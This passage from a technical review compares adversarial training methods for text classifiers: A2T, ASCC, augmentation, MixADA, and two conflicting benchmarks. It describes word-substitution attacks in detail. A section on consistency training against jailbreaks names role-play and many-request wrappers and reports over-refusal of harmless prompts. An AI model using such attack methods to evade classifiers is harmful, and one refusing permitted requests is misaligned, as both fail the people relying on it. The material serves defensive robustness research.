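Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make word-level search fast enough for repeated use in training. It takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers made by adjusting ordinary word embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This reduces the problem that "good" and "bad" are often close neighbours. The method works as follows:

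1. It trains the model for one epoch, or one pass through the training data, in the ordinary way.
2. Before the next epoch, it shuffles the training texts and begins to attack them.
3. For each text, it computes the gradient of the loss for every word's embedding. It adds up the sizes of the entries in each word's gradient, ignoring their signs, and ranks the words from the largest total to the smallest.
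4. It takes the highest-ranked word and looks up its 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.
5. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech or a cosine similarity to the original word below 0.8. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.) It also discards a neighbour if the similarity between the whole original text and the altered one is below 0.9, as measured by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.
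6. It runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one with the lowest probability for the correct label.
7. If the model now gives the wrong answer, it saves the altered text with the original label. If not, it moves to the next word in the ranking. It gives up on a text after changing 10% of the words or running the model 200 times.
8. Once it has saved enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set, it trains for one epoch on the original and altered texts together. It then returns to step 2.

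Yoo and Qi ran three of these adversarial epochs. A2T uses the gradient only to decide which word to replace first, whereas HotFlip also uses it to choose the new word. A2T instead tests the actual substitutes on the model, so it doesn't depend on a straight-line estimate of how a distant word will affect the loss.

For example, suppose the model gives this positive review of 20 words a 92% chance of being positive: "The film is slow at first, but the cast is wonderful and the final hour is moving and very funny." If the gradient for "wonderful" is (3, −4), adding the absolute values gives the word an importance of 3 + 4 = 7. If "funny" scores 5 and every other word scores less, the search starts with "wonderful".

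Suppose its neighbours include "terrific", "marvellous" and "wonder". The part-of-speech filter removes "wonder" because it is a noun. The probability of a positive review falls to 88% with "terrific" and to 71% with "marvellous", so the search keeps "marvellous" and moves on to "funny". Replacing "funny" with "amusing" lowers the probability to 64%, and replacing it with "comical" lowers it to 46%. The model now classifies the review as negative, so the search stops. A2T adds the version with "marvellous" and "comical" to the training data and labels it positive. If "comical" had not changed the classification, the search would have ended without an adversarial example, because two words are 10% of the review, which is the most it can change.

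A variant called A2T-MLM takes its substitutes from BERT, a masked language model that learned to fill in hidden words during pre-training. These substitutes suit the grammar and context better than those from a list of neighbours, but they are less likely to keep the meaning. In "the cast is wonderful", BERT might replace "wonderful" with "excellent", but "small" and "terrible" would fit the sentence just as well. A2T-MLM keeps the part-of-speech and sentence filters but doesn't compare the embeddings of the original word and its substitute.

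### How far A2T's robustness extends

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, Yelp and SNLI, and attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. On IMDB, the A2T attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against ordinary BERT. Its success rate fell to 12.7% after A2T training, but only to 34.5% after A2T-MLM training. A2T-MLM training worked better against the A2T-MLM attack, lowering its success rate from 76.6% to 48.3%, compared with 61.7% after A2T training.

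Each kind of training worked best against its own attack for both models on all four datasets. The difference was largest on SNLI, where A2T training reduced BERT's vulnerability to A2T-MLM only from 77.9% to 76.7%, while A2T-MLM training reduced it to 37.1%. A model trained against one source of substitutes can therefore remain vulnerable to another, even when the two attacks search in the same way.

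Yoo and Qi also tested four attacks that neither method had used in training. TextFooler takes substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, as A2T does, but its filters are looser. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT. PWWS uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and PSO uses another database, HowNet. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT on the two larger sets of reviews.

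| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | A2T training | A2T-MLM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 88.2% |
| IMDB, BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 87.1% |
| IMDB, PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 29.9% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 55.9% | 57.9% | 67.7% |
| Yelp, BAE | 37.8% | 34.4% | 31.3% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 67.9% | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| Yelp, PSO | 40.3% | 26.4% | 34.4% |

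Across all datasets and both models, attack success rates fell in 59 of 64 comparisons. Four of the five rises appear in the table, and three of these followed A2T-MLM training. The largest was TextFooler's on Yelp, from 55.9% to 67.7%. In the fifth, BAE's success rate on SNLI rose from 75.6% to 76.0% against RoBERTa trained with A2T.

On Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, A2T training lowered the attacks' success rate against BERT by less than 2 percentage points in five of eight cases, and differences that small could be due to chance with 1,000 texts. The attacks also remained effective after A2T training. For example, TextFooler still succeeded 92.2% of the time on SNLI.

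The source of substitutes explains only part of this pattern. In seven of eight comparisons, A2T-MLM training protected better than A2T training against BAE, which, like A2T-MLM, takes its substitutes from BERT. But A2T training protected better in only four of eight comparisons against TextFooler, which takes its substitutes from the same source as A2T.

Yoo and Qi's results also differed between old attacks and new ones. BERT trained with A2T correctly classified 94.0% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT. When TextFooler could search against the A2T-trained model itself, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

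### Repeating the search during training

A2T generates new altered texts before every epoch. Ivgi and Berant tested whether this matters by using their best-first attack in two ways. In one, they attacked a trained model once, added the resulting texts to the training set and trained a new model. In the other, they attacked the current model at every training step, so that half of each batch consisted of new adversarial texts. They also trained a model with FreeLB, the embedding method of Zhu and colleagues.

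They then attacked each model with both best-first search and TextFooler. Besides IMDB and SST-2, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The figures below are accuracy under attack.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% |
| Best-first attack, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Best-first attack, every step | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% |

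Attacking at every step worked best on all three datasets, though it made training far slower. The gain over a single attack was 24.6 points on IMDB but only 0.7 on SST-2. SST-2 sentences are short and average only about 28 allowed versions each, so repeating the search can find little more. FreeLB beat the single attack on IMDB, so training on real words isn't always better than training on embeddings.

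The quality of the search also mattered. Ivgi and Berant tried a simpler method that sampled 1,000 random versions of each text at every step and trained on the most harmful one. The resulting model's accuracy under attack on IMDB was 68.5%, about 10 points lower than that of the model trained with best-first search.

The robustness carried over to other ways of searching. A genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly recombines those that most mislead the model. Against this attack, accuracy on IMDB was 54.1% with ordinary training and 81.9% with best-first training at every step. But the genetic attack chose from the same substitutes as the attack used in training, so this test doesn't show whether the model would resist substitutes from a different source.

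*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) introduces FLAT, a method that attacks the latest version of the model three to five times during training. FLAT also learns how important each word is to the model's predictions and adds a penalty when a word and its substitute differ in importance. For example, if a model relies on "fantastic" but ignores "marvelous", an attacker can exploit that difference in many reviews, and correcting the prediction on one review may not fix the weakness.

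### ASCC: a region drawn around the synonyms

Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), a method from Dong and colleagues, combines real synonyms with gradient steps. It perturbs embeddings, but only within limits set by the list of allowed substitutes.

The embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues stay within a ball around the original text. A small ball leaves out many synonyms, and a large one includes many points far from any synonym. Jia and colleagues instead use the smallest box that contains every allowed substitute for a word, although much of the box doesn't correspond to any word. They can then calculate an upper limit on the loss across the box and prove that no combination of the allowed substitutes will change certain predictions.

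ASCC uses the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the substitutes and every straight line between them. For "good", "fine" and "great" in the example above, the hull is a triangle with an area of 0.13, while the box has an area of 0.30. When Dong and colleagues projected real word embeddings onto two dimensions, the hull's area was on average 29.2% of the box's and 8.4% of that of the smallest ball containing all the substitutes.

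Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 for "good", 0.3 for "fine" and 0.2 for "great" give the point (1.05, 0.74). ASCC assigns each substitute a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. It then changes the scores by gradient steps to make the model fail. The point stays inside the hull whatever the scores become, so ASCC doesn't need PGD's step of pulling a perturbation back inside its budget.

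The point (1.05, 0.74) still isn't a word. To move the search towards real words, ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The entropy is 1.03 for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, about 0.11 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and zero when one word has all the weight. In a test on IMDB, adding this penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. During training, the model learns from the ordinary loss on the clean text and a separate penalty, which doesn't use labels, for changing its prediction at the harmful point.

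Dong and colleagues compared five ways of training an LSTM on IMDB. Under a genetic attack, accuracy was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with the ball, 64.7% with the box, 72.5% with HotFlip's estimate applied to words and 79.0% with ASCC. The ball and ASCC both use continuous perturbations, so the large difference between them suggests that the choice of region matters more than whether training uses actual words. ASCC also raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

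The attacks in these tests used the same substitute lists as the training. An attacker with a different list could choose words outside the hull. Even inside the hull, ASCC's gradient search is not guaranteed to find the worst point.

### When a substitution changes the meaning

All these methods assume that the original label is still correct after a substitution, which Zhu and colleagues warned is hard to guarantee. Ivgi and Berant found a clear failure in which TextFooler allowed "compelling" to be replaced with "unconvincing" in a film review.

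In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how common bad substitutions are by examining 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the article, and 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a reasonable substitute for "recommend", but PWWS could also choose "urge".

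Other sources of substitutes did worse. On average, 1.2 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings were synonyms in any sense, and 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense. For BERT's top 30 suggestions for a hidden word, the averages were 0.4 and 0.1, and some suggestions were antonyms.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it as one, and they didn't ask people to judge the rest. They also counted the candidates before the attacks filtered them. But the filters didn't work well. Filtering by word similarity removed antonyms and unrelated words but did poorly at separating synonyms that matched the word's intended sense from those that matched another sense. A common sentence-similarity model gave nearly the same scores whether Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms or with antonyms.

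An adversarial search makes the problem worse because it looks for texts that change the model's answer, and reversing the meaning is an easy way to do that. If two of a word's 20 substitutes reverse the meaning, a random choice picks one of them 10% of the time. A search for the substitute that most lowers the probability of the original label will pick one much more often, especially if the model's answers closely follow the text's meaning. Training on the new text with the original label then teaches the model to ignore the reversal.

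The same errors distort measurements of robustness. If an attack's edits turn a positive review negative and the model labels it negative, the test counts this as a successful attack. Yoo and Qi suspect that this is why A2T-MLM succeeded more often on IMDB against ordinary RoBERTa (81.5%) than against ordinary BERT (76.6%). RoBERTa may have been better at detecting that the meaning had changed.

Researchers who favour discrete search respond that stricter filters can keep most labels correct. Yoo and Qi set high similarity thresholds for A2T and let it replace at most 10% of the words. They argue that counter-fitted embeddings give better substitutes than a masked language model, and point out that A2T usually raised clean accuracy slightly while A2T-MLM usually lowered it. That result fits their explanation but is indirect evidence, since they didn't ask people to check the labels.

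Ivgi and Berant did run such a check. They excluded substitutions that changed the part of speech, altered the meaning according to a sentence-similarity model, or made the text much less likely according to GPT-2. They then asked 25 graduate students to label original texts, randomly altered texts and texts from the best-first attack.

| Dataset | Original | Random substitutions | Best-first attack |
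|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

The students' accuracy stayed high, so most of the labels were still correct. The samples were small (50 to 100 texts per dataset), but accuracy was lowest on the searched texts in all three datasets. This would happen if the search favoured substitutions that changed the meaning.

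Strict filters also exclude attacks that would work in practice. Ivgi and Berant's attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time under TextFooler's looser rules, while under their own rules ordinary BERT kept 41.2% accuracy on IMDB. Someone trying to get an abusive comment past a moderation system doesn't need good grammar or exact synonyms, as long as readers understand the insult. A model trained only on careful substitutions may therefore fail on clumsy ones.

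## The case for data augmentation

Supporters of data augmentation argue that copies of training examples made in advance read more naturally than the output of a word-by-word attack, usually keep their labels and need no search during training. However, the term covers three practices, and evidence for one may not apply to the others.

### Three practices with one name

Plain augmentation makes altered copies of training examples without looking for the model's failures. Back-translation and SSMBA (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) work this way.

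Adversarial data augmentation expands the training set with texts that have already fooled one trained model. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines this method.

Yoo and Qi point out that A2T, which repeats its attack before every epoch, is also a kind of augmentation, because it adds hard examples to the training set.

The most harmful perturbation can change whenever training updates the model's parameters, so only repeating the attack during training addresses the min-max problem. Plain augmentation involves no search for this perturbation, and adversarial data augmentation involves only one.

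Si and colleagues show that attack examples become less effective after even a small change in training. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the altered reviews. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the random parts of training. The table shows each model's accuracy on the saved reviews and under a new TextFooler attack.

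| Model | Saved reviews | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT with second seed | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| BERT with third seed | 76.2% | 2.5% |

The new models were no more robust than the original. Most of the saved reviews had exploited weaknesses specific to one model, and the new attack found other weaknesses. The saved examples transferred better on SST-2, where the new models still misclassified more than half of them.

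A defence can look effective on saved attack examples even if it does nothing. Si and colleagues found that models trained with adversarial data augmentation did well on those examples but poorly under a new attack. Some earlier papers didn't state which test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to find out.

### How back-translation and SSMBA work

To back-translate the positive review "The film is slow at first, but the cast is wonderful," one model translates it into German as "Der Film ist anfangs langsam, aber die Besetzung ist wunderbar." A second model translates the German back into English, perhaps as "The movie starts slowly, but the cast is fantastic." The copy keeps the label "positive".

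SSMBA damages the text and then repairs it. It picks a share of the tokens at random, hides 80% of them, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves the other 10% alone. If it hides "slow" and "cast", the result is "The film is ___ at first, but the ___ is wonderful." A masked language model then fills the gaps, perhaps giving "The film is confusing at first, but the ending is wonderful." The new sentence is a plausible positive review, though not a paraphrase of the original.

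If SSMBA hides "wonderful", the language model might fill the gap with "terrible", and the original label would be wrong. Ng and colleagues therefore also tried labelling the copies with a classifier trained on the original data. This worked better than keeping the original labels once the classifier was accurate enough, especially when it gave probabilities instead of a single label.

### The argument for ready-made copies

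Back-translation sometimes changes the meaning of a text, but unlike an adversarial search, it doesn't select for copies whose meaning has changed. It can also change the structure of a sentence, which word substitution can't do. Because the copies don't depend on the model, a developer can check them once and reuse them.

The quality of the copies affects accuracy. Ng and colleagues compared several methods on reviews from unfamiliar sources, such as a different category of Amazon product. LSTM classifiers averaged 66.2% accuracy without augmentation, 66.5% with back-translation and 67.3% with SSMBA. Accuracy fell to 63.6% with Easy Data Augmentation, a cruder method that randomly inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces words. On MNLI genres missing from the training data, SSMBA raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.6% to 82.4%.

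Unlike those tests, Yoo and Qi's controlled test included an attacker. In it, SSMBA and back-translation added about as many new examples as A2T. The figures below are the A2T attack's success rates against BERT.

| Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
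| A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |

Even without attack examples, plain augmentation helped noticeably on IMDB, but it did little on the other three datasets. A2T training did much better on all four, though it had an advantage because the test used the same attack as the training.

On IMDB, SSMBA protected better than A2T training when the attack was changed to A2T-MLM. This attack succeeded 81.5% of the time against ordinary RoBERTa, 69.8% after A2T training and 57.0% after SSMBA. SSMBA may have done better because, like A2T-MLM, it takes its words from a masked language model. On the other three datasets, A2T training protected better than SSMBA even against A2T-MLM.

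Augmentation may also do harm when there is little training data. On Rotten Tomatoes, with about 8,500 training snippets, SSMBA raised the A2T attack's success rate against RoBERTa from 18.6% to 21.8%. A gap this small, measured on 1,000 test texts, is weak evidence.

### How much of the space the copies cover

Dong and colleagues object that random copies almost never include the hard cases. In their experiments, IMDB reviews averaged 6^108 combinations of substitutes, or about 10^84. Under the genetic attack, accuracy with ASCC was 46.0 percentage points higher than with random augmentation on IMDB and 7.8 points higher on SNLI. They attribute the larger gap on IMDB to its larger number of combinations.

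Coverage alone can't explain the difference, because A2T also trains on a tiny share of the possible texts, and Yoo and Qi found that adding more altered texts in each epoch didn't make BERT more robust. The choice of texts to add matters more. Suppose one in 10,000 altered versions of a review fools the model. Five random copies have a 0.05% chance of including such a version, while a search that succeeds on half of all reviews is 1,000 times as likely to find one.

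The objection applies most strongly to using random word substitutions as a defence against attackers who search for worst-case inputs. It is weaker when augmentation is meant to prepare a model for unfamiliar but ordinary text, because nobody has chosen that text to make the model fail.

### MixADA: training between the examples

Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the space without repeating the attack. Their method, MixADA (also known as AMDA), starts with adversarial data augmentation and then blends pairs of training examples:

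x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's internal vectors for two texts, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each text can be an original or an attack example.

Suppose a positive review has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and an altered negative review has (0.2, 0.9). With λ = 0.7, the blend is (0.76, 0.62), and its label is 70% positive and 30% negative. The model learns to change its prediction gradually between the two reviews. A set of 20,000 texts has about 200 million pairs, and each pair can produce many blends.

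The blending happens in one of BERT's upper layers. A version called TMix blends the vectors of all the tokens, while SMix blends only the vector that BERT uses to summarise the whole text. The table shows each model's accuracy on IMDB when TextFooler is run afresh against it.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Attack examples only | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| TMix only | 0.0% | 21.1% |
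| Attack examples and TMix | 4.5% | 51.8% |
| Attack examples and SMix | 17.4% | 49.2% |

For RoBERTa, combining TMix with attack examples worked far better than using either alone, but the same TMix recipe barely helped BERT. On news articles, TMix alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 25.5% to only 26.6%. Attack examples alone raised it to 44.6%, and using both raised it to 56.3%. Blending therefore seems to make attack examples more useful but not to be a reliable substitute for them. Like embedding perturbations, the blends don't correspond to any actual text.

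### Paraphrases and formats in large models

Large language models often change their answers when a user rephrases a question or lays it out differently. Several 2025 studies fine-tune models on such variations. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses GPT-4 to generate paraphrased questions with consistent answers and trains two smaller Llama models on them. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

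*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without using correct answers. The method asks the model the same question in several formats and takes a majority vote. It then trains the model to give the majority answer in every format, and pulls its less confident predictions towards its more confident ones. It skips questions on which no answer gets more than half the votes.

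Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen formats produce the same answer. If eight of ten formats give "yes" and two give "no", agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 64%. Across 11 datasets, training raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, from 66.9% to 78.5%. Its average F1, a classification score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced nearly all of both gains.

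Agreement can improve without accuracy improving. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Training reinforced the majority answers, which were often wrong on this dataset.

The improvement carried over to formats that Hejabi and colleagues had left out of training. But all the formats were ordinary templates, and the experiments didn't include jailbreaks or adversarial edits.

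*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) replaces ready-made paraphrases with a search for a harmful shift in the model's internal vectors, while limiting how much the shift can change the meaning. This improved the model's win rate on the worst phrasing of each request by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Showing that the search itself helps would require a comparison with fine-tuning on ready-made paraphrases.

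### Consistency training against jailbreaks

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to safety. Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works as follows:

1. It takes harmful requests and wraps each one in several jailbreaks, such as a role-play scenario or a long list of harmless requests.
2. It runs the model on the plain and wrapped versions.
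3. It keeps the pairs where the model refuses the plain request but answers the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.
4. It trains the model for one epoch to respond to the wrapped request as it responded to the plain one.

BCT trains the model to match its own response to the clean input, as virtual adversarial training does, but it takes wrappers from a prepared set instead of using gradients to search for perturbations. Step 3 selects prompts that fooled the starting model, and training never repeats the selection, so BCT is closer to adversarial data augmentation than to plain augmentation.

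BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations, rather than its responses, on the two prompts. The table gives averages over two jailbreak test sets and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

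| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless sets contained only 191 prompts, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in everyday use is probably much lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't test this.

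Target responses can become stale, as attacks can. Developers often reuse responses from older models, and these may be of lower quality or follow outdated rules. BCT avoids this by generating new responses from the model it is about to train. This helped in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, where the older responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The jailbreak results were mixed, perhaps because the older responses for Gemini 2.5 Flash came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and were not outdated enough to do harm.

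Generating new responses for BCT doesn't update its jailbreaks. The evaluation included both jailbreaks from training and unfamiliar ones, so the low attack success rate shows that the model generalises to some extent. But the prompts were prepared in advance, and Si and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can resist prepared attacks much better than attacks found by a new search against it.

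## Two benchmarks that rank the methods differently

Two teams trained BERT with several kinds of defence and then ran fresh attacks against each trained model. Li and colleagues found that a method based on embedding perturbations was the most robust, but Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding methods were the least robust. In their IMDB tests, these methods left BERT easier to fool, on average, than ordinary training did. The teams used different perturbation sizes, training lengths, losses and attacks. Later experiments have tested some of these differences separately.

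### A benchmark with strict limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues wanted to put defences through the same test, because earlier papers had given their attackers very different powers. They trained BERT with eleven defences on IMDB and on AG News, a set of short news articles in four categories. They then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with TextFooler, with BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and with TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with character edits. Each attack had four limits:

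- It could consider at most 50 substitutes for a word.
- It could change at most 30% of the words in a news article, or 10% in a film review.
- It could query the model at most 50 times per word of text, which is about 2,200 queries for an average article and 10,400 for an average review.
- The altered text needed a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors.

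Defenders could not use the attacker's list of substitutes. If their method needed such a list, they had to build their own from a different set of word embeddings.

The team's own method, FreeLB++, modifies FreeLB by removing the limit on the perturbation's length and taking 30 search steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The table shows accuracy under attack for FreeLB++ and some competing methods. SAFER averages the model's predictions over many copies of a text with random synonym swaps, much as RanMASK does with masked copies.

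| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
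| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ led in five of the six tests. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it came seventh of the eleven defences, slightly behind plain FreeLB. Its 1.4-point lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack on IMDB is within sampling error for 1,000 texts.

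The other embedding methods did less well. Under TextFooler, adversarial data augmentation beat both PGD and FreeLB on AG News but did worse than both on IMDB. The results therefore favour one version of embedding training, not embedding training in general.

### A benchmark with small perturbations

Altinisik and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with seven other versions, fine-tuned on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Two used plain augmentation, three used word-level attacks during training, and two, PGD-AT and LDS, perturbed the embeddings with three PGD steps within an L2 budget of 0.003. They then attacked every model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

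| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, BAE | IMDB, PSO | IMDB average | Rotten Tomatoes average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Back-translation | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| SSMBA | 81.3% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 41.8% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| A2T | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| A2T-MLM | 65.3% | 43.7% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
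| BERT-Attack | 72.8% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD-AT | 94.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| LDS | 91.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

Averaging across attacks obscures large differences between them. On IMDB, PGD-AT made TextFooler and PSO more successful but A2T and BAE less so. On Rotten Tomatoes, it gave the best protection against A2T, lowering that attack's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%. Training on examples generated by A2T lowered the rate only to 27.6%.

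A2T is the only one of the four attacks that uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. PGD-AT changes those gradients, so it may have misdirected A2T without making the model's predictions more stable. The experiments don't show whether this happened.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that word-level training gives the best robustness, because a developer can train on the same kind of edits that an attacker makes. Their IMDB results don't fit this well, since back-translation had a lower average attack success rate than all three word-level methods and beat A2T training even against the A2T attack. They suggest this is because long reviews yield more varied translations, but they didn't test it.

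Yoo and Qi had found the opposite order on the same dataset with the same attack. A2T training protected their models much better than back-translation did. Some of the disagreement between studies must therefore come from how each team trained and attacked its models, rather than from whether it perturbed words or embeddings.

### The one test that both teams ran

TextFooler on IMDB is the only combination of attack and dataset that appears in both benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that PGD training lowered the attack's success rate from 88.8% to 72.3%, and that FreeLB++ lowered it to 51.0%. Altinisik and colleagues report that PGD training raised the success rate from 80.6% to 94.7%. Both teams trained on embedding perturbations with a labelled loss, so they report opposite effects for nominally the same method.

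Li's team didn't test back-translation, the winner in Altinisik's benchmark, and Altinisik's team didn't test FreeLB++, the winner in Li's. Altinisik and colleagues chose PGD-AT and LDS as basic representatives of two kinds of embedding method, and they expect improved versions to do better. The low scores they report for embedding methods are therefore compatible with a high score for FreeLB++. This doesn't explain why basic PGD helped in one study and did harm in the other.

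### How far the search can move

The most obvious difference is the size of the perturbations. In the search that Li and colleagues used, each step divides the gradient g by its own length and multiplies it by a step size α:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α g / ‖g‖)

Here δₜ is the perturbation after t steps, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and Π shortens the result if it exceeds the budget ε. Each step therefore adds a vector of length α. The sum of two vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together. Without the shortening, this gives:

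‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖δₜ‖ + α

A search that starts at zero is at most tα from zero after t steps. If it starts at a random point, this limit increases by that point's distance from zero.

Suppose α is 0.03. Without a budget, 3 steps can reach a length of 0.09 and 30 steps can reach 0.9. With a budget of 0.1, 30 steps can reach only 0.1, so extra steps widen the search much more when there is no budget. Reaching 0.9 requires every step to point the same way. If every step were at right angles to all the earlier ones, 30 steps would reach about 0.16.

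To test the effect of the budget, Li and colleagues trained PGD and FreeLB models on AG News with different values of ε. The figures are accuracy under attack.

| Budget ε | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

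This is good evidence that a larger budget protects against TextFooler, because the comparison varies only ε. Nearly all of PGD's gain came between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Under BERT-Attack, however, FreeLB did best with the smallest budget, which fits the poor result for FreeLB++ under that attack.

The table also shows roughly how far the unlimited search went. The scores are identical with a budget of 1 and with no limit, so the perturbations probably never reached a length of 1. The scores for budgets of 0.1 and 1 differ, so at least some perturbations were longer than 0.1. Knowing α would allow a tighter estimate, but Li's team doesn't state it.

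Removing the limit raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler to 45.8%, but FreeLB++ scored 51.5% in the main comparison. Its additional steps may account for the difference. In another test, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy then declined because a longer search produces examples too unlike the original texts to be useful for training, but they didn't test this.

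It is also unclear how much FreeLB++ improves on FreeLB as Zhu and colleagues designed it. Li and colleagues say that FreeLB usually has a budget of 0.01. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the original settings as a budget of 0.15 to 0.6, with three steps of 0.025 to 0.15. If those settings are right and Li's team used 0.01, part of the 20-point improvement comes from comparing FreeLB++ with a weakened FreeLB.

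### The budgets in one unit

Published budgets are hard to compare because some limit each number in an embedding, while others limit a whole token or a whole text. Li and colleagues' formula limits the whole text. If a text has n tokens and the perturbation is equally large for each, every token can move by at most ε/√n.

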